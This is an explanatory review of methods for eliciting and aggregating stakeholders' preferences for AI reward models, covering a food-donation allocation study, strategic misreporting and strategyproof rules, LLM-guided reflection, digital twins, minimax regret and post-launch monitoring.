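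Participants first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients, described by attributes such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum with normally distributed noise to each person's answers. Many participants then wrote their own scoring rule, assigning points to each attribute, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted model. Finally, participants saw both models, without being told which was which, and the cases on which the two disagreed, then chose the model that represented them better.

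The researchers tested the fitted models and the written rules on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 people. The fitted models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average (56 to 94 per cent, depending on the person), and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the fitted models, because many participants built them last, when their views were closest to those they held during the test.

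Ten of the 15 people who had to choose between their written rule and a model fitted to their comparisons picked the fitted model. One recipient preferred his written rule, even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. A staff member emphasised poverty and income in her written rule but travel time in her comparisons, because making the comparisons led her to think about daily operations. She chose the fitted model, though like the recipient she did not decide on accuracy alone.

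For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. OPTN's lung survey counted six groups equally, but all but one of the participants here wanted unequal votes. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Even the donors thought donors should count least. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision.

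Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of donations, up from 5 per cent under human dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers face, so the gains might be smaller in real use.

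Participants generally thought the process was fair, and many came to trust the charity more. Some called the Borda vote democratic, though three had trouble thinking of an alternative. Seeing one another's models corrected some of their assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care mainly about short journeys, but many gave as much weight to need as to distance. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. The people who eat the food did not take part, so the vote included them only through the organisations that serve them.

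### Experiments with invented preferences

Vineis and colleagues compared rules for combining stakeholders' preferences in simulations of their lending and infant-health examples, using real loan records and data from a trial of home visits. They wrote the reward functions themselves, based on what such stakeholders might plausibly want, and added random noise. The experiments therefore test what happens after elicitation and don't show whether a system can learn what real stakeholders value.

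In the lending simulation, strategies that served a single stakeholder or ignored stakeholders tended to do well on predictive accuracy, but they treated demographic groups less equally and recommended a narrower range of actions. Better prediction models and more data raised accuracy and profit for the single-objective strategies but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared. Making the invented stakeholders more selfish increased the conflict between performance and fairness. In the infant-health simulation, maximising test scores without regard to cost meant visiting every family.

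The framework chooses between rules by scoring each one on several measures, such as profit and fairness. It scales each measure so that the best rule gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then takes a weighted average. This brings back the problem of scale, because a rule's score depends on which other rules are included. If two rules earn profits of 80 and 70, they score 1 and 0. Adding a bad rule that earns 20 raises the second score to 0.83, so profit now matters much less in the choice between the first two. Someone also has to choose the measures and their weights, which is another way of deciding whose interests count.

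Vineis and colleagues also derive a lower bound on a rule's overall score when a group of stakeholders misreport their expected rewards by up to δ each. The bound subtracts three amounts from the score. The first is proportional to δ and grows at most linearly with the group's size. The second is proportional to δ² and depends on how sharply the rule reacts to changes. The third arises because the proof replaces the choice of the top action with a smoother choice that gives every action some probability. More smoothing shrinks the second but enlarges the third. The bound contains constants that differ from rule to rule, and the paper does not calculate them, so a designer cannot yet use the bound to find how much misreporting a particular rule can tolerate.

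### Strategic answers

Stakeholders who know how a system combines their scores may have a reason to exaggerate. In the home-visit example, the average favours weekly visits, which the provider values at only 0.15, compared with 0.60 for phone advice. If the provider reports 1 for phone advice and 0 for both kinds of visit, phone advice wins with a total of 1.95 against 1.55 for weekly visits. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 does not prevent this. If all three stakeholders exaggerated in the same way, the average would only reflect how many of them favoured each action.

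Pooled models are also vulnerable to misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can gain under Borda by, for example, ranking the strongest rival to their favourite last. Lee and colleagues thought this was practically impossible in WeBuildAI because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. Their argument works well against attempts to influence a single decision but is weaker against steady exaggeration. A food pantry in a poor area could overstate the importance of poverty and gain a little across many donations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their claim needs testing in practice.

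Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic person can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The person exaggerates a preference about an attribute that nobody cares about but that distinguishes the action they want.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A classic theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed person, choose between two fixed options, or draw lots between rules of these two kinds. The fixed person may want what everyone else hates, and the two options may both be bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with n stakeholders, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/n of the best possible average utility.

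One proposed compromise is to take the median of the stakeholders' weights on each attribute instead of the average. Suppose three people's weights on waiting time are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third person claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the method also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated weights, a small incentive to misreport remains, but it shrinks as each person answers more questions.

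The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each attribute independently. A hospital choosing between ten patients cannot do this, because each patient comes with a fixed combination of attributes. A median rule also gives no extra weight to strong preferences, even when they are genuine. In the hospital example, it would choose policy A because the median patient gains 1 point, despite the average loss of 3.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best average as the number of people grows, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average, which is not true in such a lopsided population.

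Other methods have different drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses strategyproof methods, including random dictatorship, in which the system follows one stakeholder chosen by lot. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, but in the hospital example it would choose A 60 per cent of the time.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which people whose reports change the decision pay for what the others lose. If the provider misreported to switch the decision from weekly visits to phone advice, the total for the parent and the policy maker would fall from 1.55 to 0.95. The provider would have to pay the difference of 0.60, which is all that phone advice is worth to it, whereas reporting truthfully would leave it with 0.15. But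 payments require putting a price on each outcome, and a given sum is a much smaller burden for a rich patient than for a poor one, so few hospitals would accept such a system for allocating organs.

Designers could also keep the rule secret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that people can act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. Secrecy would make such manipulation harder, but it would also prevent the kind of scrutiny that led participants in WeBuildAI to trust the result.

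## Narrowing the gap and deciding under what remains

Better questions can narrow the elicitation gap, but designers never know for certain that it has closed, and the system has to decide cases in the meantime. Designers also need a rule for how the system should act when several reward models remain plausible.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Designers usually change a choice model when people's answers do not fit it, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer. Participants learned the points system of the game with the vehicle and the coins, then compared pairs of short routes. Some saw a figure for each route, either its summed reward or its regret (here, its shortfall from the best possible moves). Others learned to calculate one of these figures and practised judging routes by it.

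In a milder version, the researchers changed only the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by summed reward, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret. The table counts a better fit only if it was statistically significant.

| Change | Target model | People (changed group / control) | Answers fitted the target better? | Learned reward led to better play? |
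|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Figures shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
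| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not clearly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not clearly | Mixed |
| New question, game with chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not clearly | Yes |

Designers cannot show people the figures, because the figures depend on the reward the designers are trying to learn. They can train people or change the questions, though most of the groups that tested these methods were small. Answers that fit the preference model better did not guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to use summed reward followed that model closely, yet the reward learned from their answers led to worse play than the reward learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a single reward function from such answers.

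The researchers assigned the points, so they knew what participants were supposed to value. The experiment shows that designers can influence how people turn values into answers, and doing so can help. Real stakeholders bring their own values, which the same training could change. If a hospital teaches doctors to judge patients by years of life gained, the doctors' answers will fit a model based on that measure, whether or not they thought that way before.

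Telling people which aspect of a case to judge is safer than telling them how much it matters. A lender reviewing old loans may mistake good luck for a good decision. Asking "Was this the right decision, given what you knew then?" removes that ambiguity without suggesting how bad a default is. To check whether training has changed respondents' values, designers can leave a random group untrained, fit a model to each group's answers, and ask other untrained people which model's decisions they prefer. If they prefer the untrained group's model, the training may have replaced respondents' values instead of clarifying them.

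### Guided reflection in dialogue

People may also need help working out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a system that uses a language model to help them do this. A person names a value, such as respect, and comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others. The person replies and can revise the earlier comments. The system then asks about the example it is least sure how to classify. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples on the person's behalf.

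In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save. The researchers compared the system with a version that used the comments but left out the reflection, and with simple neural networks trained on up to 30 labelled examples per person.

| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
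|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, although the result for the car dilemmas was only borderline significant. The dialogue did best on respect, which people defined in very different ways, and it needed comments on only four examples. The networks did better on the car dilemmas, where people agreed more. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current language model might narrow that difference.

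These accuracy figures do not show whether the dialogue uncovered people's definitions or supplied them. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier paper on the system, gives a simplified example. In it, the system suggests considering whether the agent "steals apples from other agents", although the word "steals" already implies a judgement.

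Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so if a suggestion changed someone's definition, the new definition counted as correct, and the system had a record of how it arose. Designers could test whether suggestions change people's definitions by collecting labels before and after the dialogue and by randomly assigning people different suggestions. Some change is welcome if R is what a person would want on reflection. But if people's final definitions depend on which suggestions they saw, the dialogue has its own elicitation gap.

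### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

A longer conversation does not necessarily reveal more about a person's decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each on ten areas of their lives, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict those answers from the interview transcripts.

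GPT-5 was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7 per cent of the time. For the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up question, tailored questions did no better than fixed ones.

Su and colleagues then used another language model to look for the cause of the wrong predictions. In 85 per cent of those it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. This suggests that a better predictor would not have helped much. People had described their general values and habits, which were relevant to many of the dilemmas but did not settle them. Designers who want to know how a doctor would choose between two patients should therefore ask about such choices as well as the doctor's values.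 Participants answered each dilemma only once, so some errors may also reflect ordinary inconsistency.

Other researchers have tried replacing respondents with "digital twins", language models meant to answer new questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 100 per cent means every answer matched exactly, the twins scored 74.8 per cent. Models given only a person's demographics scored 74.6, and random answers scored 62.9. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20.

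If a designer wants to replace some human answers with predictions, the correlation between the predictions and human answers matters more than the predictions' accuracy. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a formula in which predictions with a correlation of ρ can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most ρ². With ρ = 0.20, the reduction is at most 4 per cent, so a survey of 1,000 people combined with unlimited answers from digital twins would be about as precise as a survey of 1,042 people.

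Twins can reproduce an average effect without capturing the individuals. In one framing experiment that Wang and colleagues re-analysed, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, but the correlation between people and their twins within each version was almost zero. In an experiment on sunk costs, even the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

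Two papers report more favourable results. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews matched people's answers to a standard attitude survey 83 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins built from demographics alone reached 74 per cent. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), selecting the relevant parts of a person's past answers raised exact accuracy from about 57 to 62 per cent. Twins may therefore be useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it. But if a hospital let twins answer for patients, much of each answer would come from demographic averages and the language model's own tendencies.

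### Reasons and norms as the target

All these methods are designed to find a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for many AI systems. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another. People form such rankings from reasons and values, so the ranking alone doesn't show how to extend it to new cases. For example, survey respondents who favour patients with long waits may be thinking of urgency or of fairness.

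Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a rich country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A reward model that gives every option a single number still has to score one higher or score them equally.

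Preferences can also be unacceptable. If most of a chatbot's raters do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, the chatbot will learn to permit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders instead negotiate norms suited to each AI system's role, which the system would then follow. A system that allocates kidneys would follow the standards of a fair allocator, even if many people would prefer a patient of their own religion. They add that much chatbot training already works this way, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

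A defender of elicitation can reply that designers also have to ask people to find out about norms. Asking "Which allocation is fair?" raises the same problems of wording, missing groups and answers invented on the spot. Asking for reasons helps, but the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their answers. Norms also leave much undecided. In the dispute over donor lungs, the people involved broadly agreed that urgency, survival and distance should count, but disagreed about how much each should count.

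Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as travel planning. Kidney allocation is narrow, but it involves the kind of moral dilemma that they exclude. The hospital still has to give the kidney to someone, so it will make a trade-off whether or not anyone can justify the exact weights. Eliciting those weights at least lets people criticize them.

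The critique applies more strongly to how designers use the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat elicited preferences as information about what matters rather than the final standard. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, a hospital could rule out religion as a factor, ask respondents to judge as members of a fair committee, and use their answers only to weigh the remaining factors. When respondents cannot compare two options, the system could present both to the committee.

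### Acting on several plausible reward models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three policies for allocating kidneys, each scored from 0 to 1 on years of life gained and on fairness to patients who have waited longest. A years-first policy scores (1, 0), a waiting-first policy (0, 1) and a mixed policy (0.6, 0.6). If w is the weight on years gained and 1 − w the weight on waiting, the policies' total scores are w, 1 − w and 0.6. The designers know only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

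One approach is for the designers to give each plausible weight a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected value. If they think w has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.7 and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.3, the years-first policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. This is higher than the mixed policy's 0.60, but the years-first policy carries a 10 per cent chance of a large loss.

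Minimax regret needs no probabilities. For each policy, the designers find the weight at which it falls furthest short of the best alternative, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Each policy's value changes linearly with w, so its regret is always largest at one end of the range, and the designers need to check only the two ends.

| Policy | Value if w = 0.3 | Value if w = 0.7 | Regret if w = 0.3 | Regret if w = 0.7 | Worst regret |
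|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years-first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Waiting-first | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

Minimax regret selects the mixed policy, which is never more than 0.1 worse than the best one. The usual objection is that the rule gives an unlikely weight as much influence as a likely one, which is a good reason to average instead when designers can defend their probabilities. But probabilities fitted to survey answers describe the surrogate, and designers rarely have data on how much the surrogate differs from R.

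The guarantee also requires the true weight to be inside the range. The table compares three ranges and shows the loss if the true weight is 0.2.

| Assumed range for w | Policy chosen | Calculated worst regret | Actual regret if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Years-first | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Mixed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | Mixed | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the narrowest range, the years-first policy appears to carry no risk, and the hospital suffers the largest loss. Designers could easily set the range too narrow by using a confidence interval, which allows for fitting error but not for an elicitation gap.

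The range should at least cover the estimates from different elicitation methods, with some allowance for biases the methods share. Designers can also work out which assumption their choice depends on. If the upper end of the range stays at 0.7, the mixed policy remains the choice unless they can rule out every weight below 0.5. Whether they can rule out those weights is a more useful question for stakeholders to debate than the exact value of w.

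In the loan example, the lender values refusal at 0.5 according to the ratings and 0.85 according to the gambles. For an applicant whose chance of repayment is p, lending has a worst regret of 0.85 − p and refusing has a worst regret of p − 0.5. These are equal at p = 0.675, so under minimax regret the lender lends to applicants above that point. A designer who is 80 per cent sure that the gambles are right, and weights the two values accordingly, would value refusal at 0.78 and lend only above that. The two rules therefore lead to different decisions for applicants between 0.675 and 0.78.

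### When to ask a person

The system can also pass a case to a person, which makes sense if the worst regret of the system's best option exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a review by the lender costs the equivalent of 0.05 and always finds the right answer. The system should then refuse applicants whose chance of repayment is below 0.55, lend to those above 0.80, and refer the rest. If applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lender will review a quarter of them.

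Systems often refer cases in which the top two scores are close, but average scores can be close even when the decision matters. If everyone agreed that refusal was worth 0.675, it would hardly matter whether an applicant with a 0.675 chance of repayment was approved or refused. But if refusal is worth either 0.5 or 0.85, which average to 0.675, the wrong decision about the same applicant is worse by 0.175. Designers should therefore have systems refer cases on which plausible reward models differ greatly.

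Referral helps only if the person knows something the system does not or has the authority to settle the question. A lender who rates the file after a glance may just repeat the answer the surrogate already has. The system should therefore show why it referred the case, for example that the lender's ratings favour this loan but the lender's answers about risk count against it. Reviewers also have their own interests, and a loan officer can settle what the bank wants but not what the applicant wants. Su and colleagues recommend that AI agents acting for a person check back before making value-laden choices, because even an hour-long interview did not make their predictions more accurate.

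### Asking again after launch

Preferences elicited before launch may go out of date as people's values, the available options or the facts change. The system may also change those preferences itself. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that behaviour can shape preferences as well as reflect them.

Designers need to prepare for this before launch, because they cannot collect a baseline afterwards. They can write a set of questions to repeat word for word in every later round, and introduce the system at randomly chosen sites first so that the other sites serve as a comparison. They can also ask people which influences on their views they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* calls these attitudes preference-change preferences. Someone might welcome a system that teaches them about transplant survival but object to one that changes their mind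 without their noticing.

After launch, the designers should monitor:

- answers to the fixed questions from a random panel at regular intervals, with some questions repeated within each session
- how often staff override the system, and how often the people affected appeal, broken down by stakeholder group
- the share of cases that the system refers to a person
- cases unlike any in the original survey, including new treatments and newly recorded attributes.

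A new round of elicitation should start when the panel's answers change by more than noise can explain, when overrides or appeals exceed a set limit, or when a new option or rule makes the old questions incomplete. Setting the limits before launch makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Keeping the question format stable makes the rounds comparable and may help keep panel members from dropping out. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), most respondents said an interview with an AI captured their views better than a standard survey, yet many preferred the standard survey for the next round.

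The pattern of the changes helps to identify their cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary as much within a session as between rounds | Noise | Keep the weights and pool the rounds |
| Answers are steady within a session but differ from launch, by a similar amount at all sites | Changed values, or new facts that everyone has learned | Ask for reasons, then refit the model |
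| Answers differ from launch mainly at sites that use the system | The system's influence | Freeze the weights and investigate |
| Answers stay the same but overrides rise | Wrong predictions, a missing attribute or a new kind of case | Check these before asking about values again |

Suppose 60 per cent of people at both kinds of site favour the patient who has waited longest. A year later, the figure is 70 per cent where the hospital uses the system and 62 per cent elsewhere. The 2-point rise at the other sites could be a general trend or chance. The extra 8 points are the estimated effect of the system. If each percentage comes from a separate random sample of 1,000 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect runs from about 2 to 14 points. With samples of 100, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, so the designers could not distinguish an 8-point effect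 from chance.

A system can change people's views without manipulating them. Staff, for example, may have learned from its predictions that long waits do more harm than they had thought. Designers can explain to people how their views changed and ask whether they accept the change. But people whose preferences have adapted to a system may also approve of the adaptation, so it is useful to compare their approval with what they said before launch about which influences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when values change without any new information or reasoning, the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. In that case, the latest answers should not automatically replace the earlier ones.

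For this reason, the system should not update its own weights from new behaviour. Designers can run the old and new reward models on the same recent cases and list the decisions that would change. Stakeholders can then judge, patient by patient or loan by loan, whether the new model is an improvement.
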